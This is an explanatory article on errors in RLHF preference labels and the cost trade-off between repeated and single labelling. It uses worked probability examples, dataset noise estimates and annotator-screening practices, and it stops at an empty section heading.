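# Improving preference labels without repeated labelling

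## What preference labels are and how they go wrong

A preference label records which of two AI-written responses to the same prompt a person judged to be better. Companies that build large language models, the systems behind chatbots, collect tens of thousands of these labels and train their models to produce the kind of response that people chose. This is called reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). Many of the labels are wrong. The usual remedy is repeated labelling, in which several people judge the same pair independently and the majority answer is kept. Three opinions cost about three times as much as one, and the same money could pay for better annotators, checks on their work, clearer instructions or the correction of suspect labels. Which of these is the best use of the money depends largely on why the labels are wrong.

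### From one choice to a trained model

A preference pair is a prompt with two candidate responses. In an invented example, a camper at 3,000 metres asks at what temperature water will boil. Response A gives about 90 °C, explains that air pressure is lower at that height, and adds that pasta will need longer. Response B is smoother but false. It states that water boils at exactly 100 °C everywhere, that this is a fixed physical constant, and that the camper can follow the packet with full confidence. An annotator, the person who labels the pair, reads both and clicks on one. In the simplest set-up, only that choice is recorded, without the reason for it or how close the decision was.

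Developers ask annotators to compare responses because people find this easier than writing ideal answers. In their statistical survey *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Liu, Shi and Sun (2026) point out that for qualities such as tone, safety and creativity, there is rarely one correct response that an annotator could write.

The labels usually go on to train a reward model, a second model that assigns a score r to each response. Its standard foundation is the Bradley-Terry model, under which the chance of a choice depends only on the difference between the two scores:

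P(annotator chooses A over B) = σ(r(A) − r(B)), where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z))

If the reward model currently scores A 1.5 points above B, the formula gives an 82% chance that the annotator picks A. Training adjusts the scores to make the recorded labels as probable as possible, which means minimising −log σ(r(chosen) − r(rejected)) summed over all pairs. For the camping pair, a label for A adds 0.20 to that total and a label for B adds 1.70. The label for B also pushes the scores about 4.5 times as hard, in the opposite direction. So when the model already ranks a pair correctly, a wrong label does more to worsen the scores than a correct label would do to improve them.

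Reinforcement learning then adjusts the language model to produce responses that score well, with a penalty for moving too far from its starting behaviour. Direct preference optimization (DPO) has no separate reward model. It replaces r(y) with β log(π(y)/π₀(y)), where π(y) is the probability that the model in training gives to response y, π₀(y) is the probability from a frozen copy of the starting model, and β is a constant. The rest of the formula stays the same, so training on a label preferring response B directly raises the probability of B relative to A.

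Developers no longer rely on human labels alone. When a program can check the answer, as in much of mathematics and coding, they can reward correct results directly. AI annotators, which are models that pick the better response, supply more labels than people can. People still make the judgements that no program can check, compare finished models side by side, and verify the smaller sets of labels that guide AI annotators. In *Skywork-Reward-V2* (2025), for example, human-verified pairs guide the AI annotators that label the rest. With this approach, an error in the verified pairs can spread to many AI labels.

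### Four causes of a surprising label

Suppose the label for the camping pair comes back in favour of B. The annotator may have skimmed both answers at the end of a long shift or clicked on the wrong side. In *Aligning to Illusions*, Wu (2026) tested how firmly people hold such choices. Fifty people compared AI responses, and on a fifth of the trials the next page presented the response they had rejected as the one they had picked and asked them to justify it. They missed 91% of the 200 swaps, and some gave reasons that fitted only the response they had rejected. Their original clicks may still have been right, but a click need not rest on a firm judgement. Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026) argue in *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* that some labels express no preference at all.

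Missing knowledge can lead to the same label. An annotator who doesn't know that the boiling point falls with altitude can read both responses carefully and still choose B. In the tests behind *Skywork-Reward-V2*, people without AI help for fact-checking matched the verified labels less often than AI annotators under human guidance did, especially on objective tasks. *First-Order In-Context Shapley*, by Song, Watson and colleagues at Google (2026), describes a possible example of missing knowledge, found in an audit of HelpSteer2, a dataset of responses with human ratings. A list of references on road reporting that the team could not verify had received the top helpfulness score, 4 out of 4, while a similar response with invented statistics had received a 1 from its annotator.

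Labels can also reflect a bias that many annotators share. Response B sounds confident, and people tend to trust confident text. *Human Feedback is not Gold Standard* (2023) varied how assertive responses were and compared crowd workers' error reports with those of experts. The crowd workers were less likely to spot factual errors in assertive responses. *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data* (2026) raises the possibility that working conditions also bias a whole group of annotators in the same direction. *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog* (2025) compares how closely certain surface features correlate with human choices and with reward model scores, and warns that a reward model may amplify a slight bias in its training labels.

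Genuine disagreement would arise if response B were also correct, but four paragraphs long, with the physics and a table of cooking times. Some careful, informed annotators would prefer the short answer and others the long one. Neither group would be making a label error, if a label error is a label that differs from the one the same annotator would give with full care and the relevant knowledge.

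Extra votes correct careless mistakes, because different people slip on different pairs and the majority outvotes them. They correct mistakes from missing knowledge only when most annotators have that knowledge. If one annotator in five knows that water boils at a lower temperature at altitude and the rest rely on the familiar 100 °C, five votes will usually favour B, and the wrong label will look more reliable than a single vote would. Extra votes don't correct a shared bias, because each added annotator has it too. Where people disagree in taste, a majority vote records the more common preference and discards the other. A single label in favour of B looks the same in all of these cases, so whoever is paying for labels can't tell from it whether more votes would help.

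### Agreement is not accuracy

Projects without an answer key usually report inter-annotator agreement: how often two annotators give the same label. Shen, Sharma and Qin (2024), in *Towards Data-Centric RLHF*, cite figures of 76% for a summarisation dataset and 73% for general instructions. Such percentages overstate the achievement, because two people who click at random on two options agree half the time. Cohen's kappa corrects for this. It is

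κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

and it runs from 1 for perfect agreement through 0 for the level that chance alone would produce, to negative values below that. Here are invented results for two annotators, Ana and Ben, who label the same 100 pairs.

| | Ben: first response | Ben: second response | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ana: first response | 37 | 14 | 51 |
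| Ana: second response | 13 | 36 | 49 |
| Total | 50 | 50 | 100 |

They agree on 37 + 36 = 73 pairs. If their choices were unrelated, they would both pick the first response on 0.51 × 0.50 of the pairs and both pick the second on 0.49 × 0.50, for a total of 50%. Kappa is therefore (0.73 − 0.50) / (1 − 0.50) = 0.46. Fleiss' kappa is a related measure that handles more than two annotators. *The Paradox of Preference* (Devanathan, Nathan and Kumar, 2024) reported a Fleiss' kappa of 0.64 for three annotators who compared the outputs of two models on 160 prompts.

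One can calculate accuracy from such numbers under strong assumptions. If every pair has a right answer, and Ana and Ben each find it with the same probability p and err independently, they agree with probability p² + (1 − p)². Setting that equal to 0.73 gives p ≈ 0.84, or an error rate of 16% each. The calculation fails when annotators share errors. Suppose both always choose the longer response, and the screen shows the two responses in random order. They agree on every pair and kappa is 1, but their accuracy is only the share of pairs in which the longer response is better. On the camping pair, both would choose 100 °C. Agreement can also understate accuracy, because genuine differences in preference lower kappa even when no label is wrong.

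Low agreement is just as ambiguous. HH-RLHF is a widely used dataset of helpfulness and harmlessness conversations from the AI company Anthropic. Participants in Wu's experiment matched its existing labels only 56.1% of the time, and the dataset's own researchers and annotators had agreed 63% of the time. If both options are chosen equally often, those figures correspond to kappas of about 0.12 and 0.26. Careless labelling could explain such low agreement, but so could hard comparisons, because Shen and colleagues found that the two responses in an HH-RLHF pair are often very similar.

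### How many labels in public datasets are wrong

Nobody knows the true error rate of a large preference dataset, because there is no ground truth to check it against. *Clean First, Align Later* (2025) had the same problem when it compared methods for cleaning such data. Published estimates instead measure how often a model contradicts the recorded label.

*Optimal Transport for LLM Reward Modeling from Noisy Preference* (Pan, Yang and colleagues, 2026) gives the widest-ranging recent estimates of label noise, at 38.97% for HH-RLHF and 3.58% for HelpSteer, a dataset of human-rated responses from Nvidia. Each estimate is the share of items flagged by Cleanlab, an open-source library that takes a classifier's predicted probability for each possible label and flags items where the predictions confidently contradict the recorded label.

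The 39% figure is a poor estimate of how many HH-RLHF choices are wrong, for two reasons. First, the method scores responses one at a time. Pan and colleagues counted 321,600 samples in HH-RLHF, exactly twice the 160,800 pairs in its training set, which implies that their classifier had to decide whether each response, on its own, was a winner or a loser. But a mediocre response can rightly be chosen over a terrible one, and a good response rejected for an excellent one, so a correct label on a pair can look wrong when each response is judged alone. HelpSteer avoids this problem because its annotators rated each response on a scale, so the gap between 39% for HH-RLHF and under 4% for HelpSteer partly reflects how the two datasets record judgements. Second, the figure depends on how good the classifier is. A classifier that had learned nothing would disagree with about half the labels in a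 balanced dataset even if every label were correct, and the figure for SHP, a dataset of Reddit answers, is 47.77%.

Different methods give different numbers for the same data. Song and colleagues also audited HH-RLHF, using an AI model, Gemini 3.1 Pro, as arbitrator. It was shown each pair beside a similar one and told to leave the label unchanged when the two responses were about equally good. For UltraFeedback, whose labels come from an AI annotator, *PLC-DPO* (2026) reports how often an independent reward model scored the rejected response higher.

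| Dataset | What contradicted the label | Share of labels | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| HH-RLHF, single responses | Cleanlab | 39.0% | Pan and colleagues |
| HH-RLHF, test pairs | Three language models | about 37% | Song and colleagues |
| HH-RLHF, random test pairs | AI arbitrator | 18.4% | Song and colleagues |
| HH-RLHF, random training pairs | AI arbitrator | 14.9% | Song and colleagues |
| UltraFeedback, held-out pairs | Independent reward model | 22.9% | *PLC-DPO* |
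| UltraFeedback, single responses | Cleanlab | 6.1% | Pan and colleagues |
| HelpSteer, single responses | Cleanlab | 3.6% | Pan and colleagues |

The arbitrator's figures come closest to measuring label error, since they leave out the close calls. Some of the labels it faulted are hard to defend. In one test pair, a user who has been drinking asks about driving home, and the label favours the response that suggests a trial drive over the one that offers to call a taxi. But arbitrators can be wrong too. When Song and colleagues gave the flagged test pairs to two more AI models, all three models returned the same verdict on only 48% of them. Gemini had judged 191 labels wrong, and all three models agreed that 38 of those were wrong.

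Even a perfect model would contradict some honest labels. Under the Bradley-Terry model, when two responses differ by one point in score, 27% of labels favour the lower-scored one even if every label is recorded correctly. *Reliability-Weighted Direct Preference Optimization* (Luo, Kesireddy and Vallepu, 2026) uses this to derive a limit on how well reversed labels can be detected. If an observer knows the true score difference d and initially thinks a label is equally likely to be intact or reversed, their best guess after seeing that one label is wrong with probability 1 / (1 + e^|d|). That is 27% at a difference of one point and about 2% at four points. A contradiction is therefore strong evidence of a reversed label only when the scores are far apart, and many contradictions arise on pairs with close scores.

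### What wrong labels do to the trained model

Researchers can measure the harm more directly by reversing a known share of labels they treat as correct and training on the result. Gao, Alon and Metzler (2024) ran an early systematic version in *Impact of Preference Noise on the Alignment Performance of Generative Language Models*. They had a small language model write pairs of summaries and pairs of dialogue responses, then labelled the pairs using a larger reward model's scores, which they treated as correct. They corrupted between 5% and 50% of the labels, trained the small model with DPO, and counted how often its new responses beat its old ones.

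When fewer than 30% of the labels were wrong, ten more percentage points of error lowered the win rate by less than ten points. Above 40%, the same increase lowered it by 20 to 30 points. Training still helped slightly when 45% of the labels were wrong, but did harm at 50%, where the labels carry no information.

*TUR-DPO* (2026) reports a similar early decline on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems. The win rate of ordinary DPO fell from 58.7% with clean labels to 56.2%, 47.6% and 42.1% with 10%, 20% and 30% of the labels flipped.

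A short calculation, which follows from the model of reversed labels that Luo and colleagues use, accounts for much of this. Let p be the chance that a label favours response A before any flipping. If a share ε of labels then flips at random, the chance becomes

½ + (1 − 2ε)(p − ½)

For the camping pair, where p is 82%, the expected share of labels favouring response A falls to 76% when 10% of labels are flipped, 63% at 30% and 53% at 45%. Response A stays ahead throughout, so a model with enough data still learns the right order. But the lead shrinks, and the number of labels needed to detect it grows roughly as 1/(1 − 2ε)², where ε is the flip rate. Compared with no flips, detecting the lead takes about 1.6 times as many labels at 10%, 6 times at 30% and 100 times at 45%.

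Reward models behave much as the formula predicts. When Shen and colleagues flipped 30% of the labels, their reward models kept between 79% and 95% of their best accuracy, but the predicted probabilities moved towards 50%. The usual test, which measures how often a model ranks a pair correctly, can therefore miss the damage. In Wu's experiments on HH-RLHF, flipping 10% of the labels lowered this accuracy by 0.9 points. The average gap between the scores of chosen and rejected responses halved with 16% of labels flipped for a small reward model and 33% for a larger one. Wu also used the small models to pick the best of up to 64 responses. With half the labels flipped, the model's picks were no better than random, though the scores it gave them kept rising as it had more responses to choose from.

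Wrong labels do the most harm on pairs with close scores. When Wu flipped the 30% of labels with the narrowest score gaps, the training signal nearly vanished, whereas flipping the 30% with the widest gaps left most of it in place. *How Well Can Preference Optimization Generalize Under Noisy Feedback?* (Im and Li, 2025) proves a related result in a simplified setting, where learning from N pairs still works at any flip rate up to one half minus a margin proportional to √(log N / N). The margin widens as preferred and rejected cases become harder to tell apart, so training tolerates more random error when there are more pairs and the two kinds of case differ more clearly.

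Devanathan and colleagues found almost no harm from flipping labels when they trained a 7-billion-parameter model with DPO and scored it on MT-Bench, a conversation test with an AI judge. With human labels, the model scored 6.72 with no flips and 6.70 with half the labels flipped. But it had scored 6.75 before training, so the clean human labels had produced no gain for the flips to reduce. With labels from an AI annotator, the score rose to 6.99, and it was still 6.98 with 75% of the labels flipped. Because that gain remained when most labels were reversed, it cannot have come from which response was marked as better, and such a test is of little use for judging label quality.

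Real data has lower error rates than the higher ones in these experiments, and fixing its errors brings correspondingly modest gains. Song and colleagues corrected or removed about 3,900 pairs flagged as faulty out of 160,490 in HH-RLHF, then retrained with DPO. Accuracy on the original test labels rose from 68.45% to 68.96%, with one training run for each version of the data.

Nearly all of this evidence concerns errors that are random or cluster on close pairs. The reassuring arithmetic doesn't hold for a bias that annotators share, because a shared bias can move p to the wrong side of one half. If 70% of annotators prefer a confident but false claim that water boils at 100 °C on a mountain, the Bradley-Terry model fits their labels best by scoring that response 0.85 points above the true one, and more labels from the same pool of annotators only make the estimate of that wrong gap more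 precise.

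## What repeated labelling buys and when it is worth the cost

Voting removes random mistakes at a rate that simple probability predicts. Whether the extra votes are worth the money depends on the alternatives, mainly labelling new pairs or hiring more accurate annotators. When new pairs cost almost nothing to produce, as is common with preference data, labelling many pairs once usually trains a better model than labelling fewer pairs several times. Repeated labelling is the better choice when pairs are expensive or when each label has to be right.

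### The error left after a majority vote

Suppose each annotator mislabels a pair with probability p, and annotators err independently. A majority of three is wrong when exactly two of them err or all three do, which happens with probability

3p²(1 − p) + p³

If p is 25%, the two terms are 14.06% and 1.56%, so the majority is wrong on 15.6% of pairs. Five annotators produce a wrong majority only if at least three of them err, and the same reasoning gives 10.4%. For any odd number k of votes, the formula is

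error after k votes = Σ C(k, i) × pⁱ × (1 − p)^(k − i), summed from i = (k + 1)/2 to i = k

where C(k, i) is the number of ways to choose which i of the k annotators err. An error rate of 25% is plausible for difficult preference data. Two annotators who err independently at that rate agree on 62.5% of pairs, close to the 63% agreement behind HH-RLHF.

The formula assumes that all annotators are equally good. *Get Another Label?* (Sheng, Provost and Ipeirotis, 2008) gives a formula for when the majority vote of three unequal annotators is more accurate than the best of them alone. With error rates of 15%, 25% and 35%, that formula gives a majority that is wrong 15.1% of the time, so the best annotator alone would do as well with a third of the labels.

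It also assumes that all pairs are equally hard. If annotators err on 5% of votes for half the pairs and 45% for the other half, the average error rate is still 25%, but taking the majority of three votes leaves 21.6% of labels wrong instead of 15.6%, and taking the majority of five leaves 20.4% wrong. The easy pairs hardly need the extra votes, and the hard ones need far more than five. *Don't Label Twice* (Dorner and Hardt, 2024) shows that uneven difficulty can only reduce the benefit of voting, provided that most annotators would get each pair right.

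### What a more accurate label is worth

To compare a few accurate labels with many poor ones, it helps to put both on one scale. With a share p of labels flipped at random, the number needed to detect a preference grows roughly as 1/(1 − 2p)². The value of a single label is therefore roughly

(1 − 2p)²

A flawless label is worth 1 and a coin flip is worth 0. A label with a 25% chance of error is worth 0.25, so four of them equal one flawless label. For a majority label, p is the chance that the label is still wrong after the vote.

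| Votes per pair, each with 25% error | Error of the majority | Value of the majority label | Value per vote |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 25.0% | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| 3 | 15.6% | 0.47 | 0.16 |
| 5 | 10.4% | 0.63 | 0.13 |
| 7 | 7.1% | 0.74 | 0.11 |

Each extra vote improves the label but lowers the return on the money spent. Three votes on one pair yield 0.47, while one vote on each of three pairs yields 0.75.

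This rule of thumb works best when the preferences to be learned are slight. It holds only if labelling errors are random regardless of what the responses contain, new pairs are as informative as the old ones, and the model combines evidence across many pairs and is still improving with more data.

If both options win about equally often, and two annotators err independently at the same rate p, then (1 − 2p)² equals their Cohen's kappa. A team can therefore estimate the value of its labels by having two people label the same small sample. Ana and Ben's kappa of 0.46 would make each of their labels worth about 0.46. The estimate is too high if the annotators share errors and too low if they differ in taste.

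By the same rule, a label from an annotator with a 15% error rate is worth 0.49 of a flawless label, compared with 0.25 at a 25% error rate. If pairs are free, the better annotator is therefore worth almost twice the price of the weaker one, and a flawless annotator would be worth four times the price. A budget that pays for 30,000 labels at 25% error could buy one label on each of 30,000 pairs, worth 7,500 flawless labels, or three votes on each of 10,000 pairs, worth about 4,700. If annotators with a 15% error rate charge 50% more per label, the same budget buys one label on each of 20,000 pairs, worth 9,800.

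### Adding the cost of the pair

So far we have assumed that a new pair costs nothing beyond its label. Suppose instead that producing one costs as much as c labels. A pair with k votes then costs c + k, and the best k gives the most value per unit cost. With 25% error, one vote gives 0.25/(c + 1) and three give 0.47/(c + 3), so three votes are better than one only if producing a new pair costs more than about 1.25 labels. This threshold falls as annotators get worse.

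| Error of one vote | Error of a three-vote majority | Three votes beat one if a pair costs more than |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 2.8% | 4.1 labels |
| 15% | 6.1% | 2.5 labels |
| 25% | 15.6% | 1.25 labels |
| 35% | 28.2% | 0.8 labels |
| 40% | 35.2% | 0.7 labels |

Even for annotators who are barely better than chance, the break-even cost of a pair never drops below 0.6 labels, and most preference pairs cost less than that. *Skywork-Reward-V2* puts the cost of each annotated pair at between $0.10 and $0.70, for 10 seconds to 5 minutes of work. If a model costs $10 per million tokens (a token is a word or part of a word) and each response is 500 tokens long, two responses cost one cent, which is at most a tenth of a label. A second annotator doesn't save any reading time either, since they have to read both responses from the beginning.

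Some pairs cost more than their labels. A specialist may have to write the prompt, or the two responses may be coding projects that each took an AI agent hours of computing. If a pair costs as much as five labels and annotators err 25% of the time, five votes are the best odd number and give about 50% more value per dollar than one vote. Accurate annotators are also worth more when pairs are expensive. With free pairs, an annotator with a 15% error rate was worth 1.96 times the price of one with a 25% error rate. When a pair costs as much as one ordinary label, the more accurate annotator is worth 2.92 times the price, because a less accurate label also wastes more of the money spent on the pair.

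A similar calculation applies when the goal is to estimate an average, such as how often one model's responses beat another's. The random error in that average, measured as its variance, is

variance = (item variance + label variance / k) / n

for n pairs with k votes each. Item variance measures how much pairs differ from one another in the average vote they would receive from endlessly many annotators. Label variance measures how much individual votes on the same pair scatter around that average. More votes shrink only the second part, while more pairs shrink both. A budget worth B labels pays for n = B/(c + k) pairs, and substituting this into the formula gives the lowest variance at

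k = √(c × label variance / item variance)

Suppose two models are about equally good and annotators err 25% of the time. If votes for the two models count as +1 and −1, the item variance is 0.25 and the label variance is 0.75, so the best number of votes per pair is k = √(3c), where c is the cost of a pair divided by the cost of a label. When a pair costs as much as three labels, three votes are best. When it costs a tenth as much as one label, the formula gives 0.55, which in practice means one vote.

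### Keeping the votes separate

A majority label discards the margin of the vote, so unanimous and split pairs get the same weight in training. With three votes per pair and a 25% error rate per vote, annotators are unanimous on 44% of pairs, and only 3.6% of those majority labels are wrong. The other 56% of pairs split two to one, and the majority is wrong on 25% of them. A two-to-one majority is no more accurate than a single label because two of the votes cancel out.

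Keeping the vote margin recovers some of the loss. Averaging the three votes, so that a split verdict counts one third as much as a unanimous one, raises their value from 0.47 to 0.50. Weighting each verdict by its reliability raises it to 0.52. Both are well below the 0.75 that three new pairs would provide, so keeping the margin makes better use of votes already bought but is only a weak reason to buy more.

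Majority labels also distort a reward model's scores. Under the Bradley-Terry model, a response that leads by 1.5 points wins 82% of single votes but 91% of three-vote majorities. To fit the majority labels, a reward model would need a gap of 2.3 points, which would make it overconfident about how any one person would choose.

Cheng, Asi and Duchi (2022), in *How many labelers do you have?*, analysed both effects for a classifier trained on m votes per item. When the classifier's assumptions about how people vote are correct, the variance of the direction it learns falls roughly as 1/m with separate votes but only as 1/√m with majority labels. Going from one vote to nine reduces the variance about ninefold with separate votes and threefold with majority labels. Majority labels also inflate the classifier's scores by a factor of roughly √m.

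In this idealised case, nine votes on one item are about as informative as single votes on nine items. This differs from the rule of thumb because the two make different assumptions. In the model of Cheng and colleagues, an item's features fully determine how likely each vote is, so its votes have nothing else specific to the item in common. The rule of thumb assumes that all votes on a pair are noisy copies of a single full-care label. That label may itself depart from the general pattern, and extra votes on the pair only confirm the departure.

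The advantage of separate votes depends on a correct voting model. If it is wrong, for instance because it ignores differences between annotators, the variance with separate votes no longer falls as votes are added, while majority labels still improve as 1/√m. On two real datasets and one partly simulated one, Cheng and colleagues found that separate votes gave lower classification error and more realistic probabilities than majority labels.

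The advantage also depends on how noisy the votes are. In *Repeated Labeling Using Multiple Noisy Labelers*, Ipeirotis, Provost and colleagues (2010) trained classifiers on weighted copies of each item, one for each distinct label it had received. This beat majority voting on all eight datasets when simulated annotators were right 60% of the time, but had no advantage when they were right 80% of the time.

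### Errors that voting cannot remove

Now suppose the errors are not independent. On a tenth of the pairs, 80% of annotators choose the wrong response, as they might on the boiling-point question if only one in five knew the answer. On the remaining pairs they err 18.9% of the time, so the average is again 25%. Three votes leave 17.4% of all labels wrong and five leave 13.9%, compared with 15.6% and 10.4% when errors are independent. With unlimited votes, the error on the ordinary pairs disappears, but the majority is certain to be wrong on the difficult tenth, so the overall error rate can never fall below 10%.

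More votes make the labels on those difficult pairs less accurate. A single vote is right on 20% of them, a three-vote majority on about 10%, and a five-vote majority on 6%. The total error falls only because the gains on ordinary pairs are larger. Having the same annotators label new pairs doesn't help either, since four out of five labels on similar questions will repeat the mistake. Anything that lowers the 80% error rate of a single vote does help, such as an annotator who knows the subject or a tool for checking facts.

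The error floor is hard to see from the votes alone. If each annotator has an 80% chance of mislabelling a pair, three annotators will unanimously choose the wrong response 51% of the time and the right one less than 1% of the time. A project that measured quality by unanimity would count these wrong labels among its better ones. To estimate the floor, the project needs other labels, such as expert judgements on a random sample of pairs.

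Dong, Hou and colleagues (2026), in *Labels or Preferences?*, reached a similar conclusion about mixing cheap and expensive information. In their problem, two AI models predict the same quantity, and a person can either say which prediction is closer or, at a higher cost, establish the true value. They proved that if true values become a negligible share of the data, the estimate can stay wrong however much data there is. Whether the cheap comparisons are worth adding depends on how much information they provide for their cost.

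### Why published results point in different directions

Published advice ranges from labelling every item several times to never labelling an item twice. Much of the difference comes from what the labels are for, what an item costs, and how robust the learner is to noise.

The strongest case for single labels concerns testing. Dorner and Hardt, in a paper they revised in April 2026, asked how to use a fixed number of labels to find the more accurate of two classifiers. If labels are correct with probability q and the true accuracies differ by ε, the better classifier leads by (2q − 1)ε on average per test item. A standard bound on the chance of picking the wrong classifier depends on the number of items times the square of that lead. This gives the same value per label as the rule of thumb, since (2q − 1)² equals (1 − 2p)². A majority of three votes is at most 2.25 times as valuable as a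 single label but costs three times as much, so single labels are the better choice when items are free.

Comparing bounds doesn't show which design is better, so Dorner and Hardt used a theorem about the probability of rare outcomes to prove the result for sufficiently large budgets. For smaller budgets, they checked almost five billion combinations of settings by computer and found no meaningful exception.

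A reward model is a binary classifier of preference pairs, and Dorner and Hardt name reward modelling as a prominent use of binary labels. Labelling 3,000 pairs once each is therefore a better way to compare how well two reward models rank responses than labelling 1,000 pairs three times each.

Dorner and Hardt list exceptions, one of which is when the accuracy figure itself matters. Labels with 25% random error make a reward model that is 90% accurate appear 70% accurate, and one that is 80% accurate appear 65% accurate. The order is right, but both figures are too low and the gap is half its true size. Another exception is when items are expensive. A third is when label errors favour the worse classifier, which could happen if one reward model has learned to prefer long answers, as the test annotators do. Dorner and Hardt also recommend collecting several labels on a small sample before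 the main work begins, to find ambiguities in the task and improve the instructions.

Khetan, Lipton and Anandkumar (2017), in *Learning from Noisy Singly-Labeled Data*, studied training instead of testing. Their algorithm trains a model, estimates each worker's reliability from how often the worker disagrees with the model, and retrains with labels weighted by that reliability. This works even with one label per item, provided each worker labels many items. They proved that one label per item gives the best guarantee when workers are at least 82.5% accurate, items are free, and the fixed budget is large enough.

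The rule of thumb has no such threshold, because it favours single labels at any accuracy when pairs are free. The threshold comes from the form of the guarantee, which is an upper limit on the model's extra error. For r labels per item, the limit is proportional to √r / V, where V is the value of the r votes weighted by reliability. With 25% label error, √r / V is 4.0 for one label and 3.3 for three, so three labels give the better guarantee. With 15% label error, the values are 2.0 and 2.2, so one label is better. The rule of thumb also puts V under the square root, which reduces the effect of noise and favours one label in both cases.

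A model's actual error can be lower than the upper limit, and in experiments Khetan and colleagues found single labels best far below the threshold. In one simulation with ten image categories, only a fifth of the workers were reliable and the rest answered at random, so just 28% of labels were correct. Their algorithm still did best with one label per image. A standard method that estimates reliability only from agreement between workers improved as labels per image rose from one to five, because it can't assess a worker unless others have labelled the same images. They also tested real crowd workers' labels for MS-COCO, a collection of everyday photographs. With a total of 35,000 annotations and between one and seven per image, one was again best.

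The evidence for repetition comes from different conditions. Sheng and colleagues trained decision trees, which classify an item through a series of yes-or-no questions, on 12 datasets whose labels they flipped at random. When labels were 60% accurate and a new item cost as much as three labels, five votes per item beat single labels on 11 datasets and tied on the other. This is consistent with the rule of thumb, which gives five votes about 1.7 times the value of single labels for the same money. Extra votes also helped more when they went to doubtful items. Average accuracy was 79.5% when items were chosen by the uncertainty of both the votes and the model, compared with 73.7% when votes were spread evenly.

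Other results from the same experiments don't fit the rule. On a dataset of edible and poisonous mushrooms with 60% accurate labels, repeated labelling worked better even when new items were free. At 80% accuracy, starting from 50 examples, labelling new items worked better. Sheng and colleagues explain that repetition does better once the learning curve flattens and more examples of the same quality no longer improve the model much. Decision trees can reach that point early, probably because they tend to fit individual wrong labels instead of averaging them out. Bertram, Fürnkranz and Müller (2022), in *Quantity vs Quality*, saw a similar pattern when they added noise to MNIST, a set of images of handwritten digits. On a fixed budget, relabelling old examples became more important as the noise increased.

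Large language models seem to be less affected by noisy labels than decision trees are. Dorner and Hardt cite 2021 experiments by Chen, Yu and Bowman in which fine-tuned language models, at realistic noise levels, gained more from single labels on more examples than from repeated labels. Reward models are usually fine-tuned language models too, so these experiments are a closer guide to preference data than experiments with decision trees.

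### Evidence from preference data

A direct test on preference data would compare two reward models trained on equal labelling budgets, one with single labels for many pairs and the other with majority labels for a third as many. *Rethinking Bradley-Terry Models in Preference-Based Reward Modeling* (2024) reports the closest experiments, which used 40,000 simulated labels with error rates from 5% to 38% and, separately, 5,000 to 40,000 labels of fixed quality. Bradley-Terry models did best when fewer than 10% of labels were wrong, while models trained as ordinary classifiers lost less performance as errors increased. The value of an accurate label therefore depends partly on how developers train the reward model. Because the experiments varied quality and quantity separately, they don't show how much of one is worth giving up for the other.

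*Rethinking Reward Model Evaluation* (2024) holds the number of comparisons fixed, but it varies how many responses to each prompt the simulated annotators compare. It tests how well a reward model's accuracy on the resulting test set predicts the performance of a language model that relies on the reward model. When the language model returned the highest-scoring of several responses, comparing more responses per prompt improved the prediction, though the benefit soon faded when the total number of comparisons was small. When the language model was trained with reinforcement learning, there was no significant benefit.

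*Reward Learning from Best-of-N Preference Data* (2026) suggests another way to put more effort into each training example. An annotator chooses the best of N responses, and the winner is then paired with another response. The theory favours a larger N when human labels are scarce and a smaller N when they are cheap. But the paper understates the number of comparisons needed. It gives a maximum of log₂ N for a simple tournament, which is actually the number of rounds. Finding the best of eight responses takes three rounds but seven comparisons, so the extra effort is considerable unless annotators can pick the winner at a glance, as they may be able to with images.

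In *Skywork-Reward-V2*, adding 12 million uncurated preference pairs to a smaller verified set produced almost no improvement, whereas adding curated pairs improved the reward model steadily. By the rule of thumb, 12 million pairs with random errors should have produced a large gain, even at a high error rate. Either the uncurated pairs contained errors that don't average out, or they added little to what the model had already learned. In both cases, the assumptions that favour single labels had failed, but the curation that succeeded combined human checking with AI labelling and did not use a majority vote among annotators.

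## Choosing annotators and checking their work

A more accurate annotator improves the label on every pair they judge, so the money for second and third votes may be better spent on finding accurate annotators and keeping them careful. Selection mainly reduces errors from missing knowledge, and checks mainly reduce errors from carelessness. Checks vary enormously in cost because some need thousands of labels to distinguish careful work from slightly careless work, while others need a few dozen.

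### Screening and training

OpenAI's early projects relied on close supervision of a small workforce. For *Learning to summarize from human feedback* (2020), Stiennon and colleagues trained annotators to match the researchers' judgements and measured agreement throughout the project. Annotators agreed with researchers on 77% of pairs, while researchers agreed with one another on 73%. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang et al., 2022) describes the screening test OpenAI used to select about 40 contractors for InstructGPT, a forerunner of ChatGPT. The test measured, among other things, how well applicants recognised sensitive content and how closely their rankings of responses matched the researchers'.

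A second group of annotators from the same suppliers judged InstructGPT's responses without taking the test. They agreed with one another on 77.3% of comparisons, against 72.6% for the screened group. These rates provide no evidence that the test improved ordinary comparisons. But they don't measure accuracy, so the screened group may still have been more accurate, particularly on the sensitive content that the test emphasised.

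For its 2023 dataset HelpSteer, Nvidia gave applicants a course and preliminary assignments, and only those who passed joined the project. *HelpSteer3-Preference* (Wang, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) describes a later Nvidia dataset with separate entry requirements for annotators in each subject. More than 6,400 people from 77 countries and regions took part.

| Pool | Entry requirement | Pairs | Weighted kappa |
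|---|---|---|---|
| General | Standard | 18,638 | 0.896 |
| Science and mathematics | Relevant degree | 4,918 | 0.894 |
| Code | Work experience in software engineering | 8,857 | 0.897 |
| Languages other than English | Fluency | 8,063 | 0.857 |

Annotators rated each pair on a six-step scale, from one response being much better to the other being much better. Wang and colleagues collected three to five labels per pair, kept the three that agreed most, and dropped pairs on which even those three differed widely. They then calculated weighted kappa, a version of Cohen's kappa that penalises large differences between two ratings more than small ones. The values were near 0.9, but because outlying labels had already been removed, they don't show that the annotators' work was almost perfect.

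A filter like this can produce agreement even when annotators choose at random. If five people flip coins to choose between two options, at least three of them always match, so the filtered labels would agree perfectly. A six-step scale reduces this effect but doesn't remove it. The code pool's value is also only 0.001 above the general pool's, and the other two specialist pools' values are below the general pool's, though the specialists' pairs may have been harder.

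Training can change how annotators use a scale as well as how carefully they judge. Ratings cluster around "better" in the general, science and code pools, which Scale AI managed, but around a tie in the language pool, which Translated managed. Wang and colleagues suggest that Scale AI may have trained its annotators, deliberately or not, to give stronger verdicts, although the language prompts may also have been easier and the responses closer in quality.

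### What specialists add and what they cost

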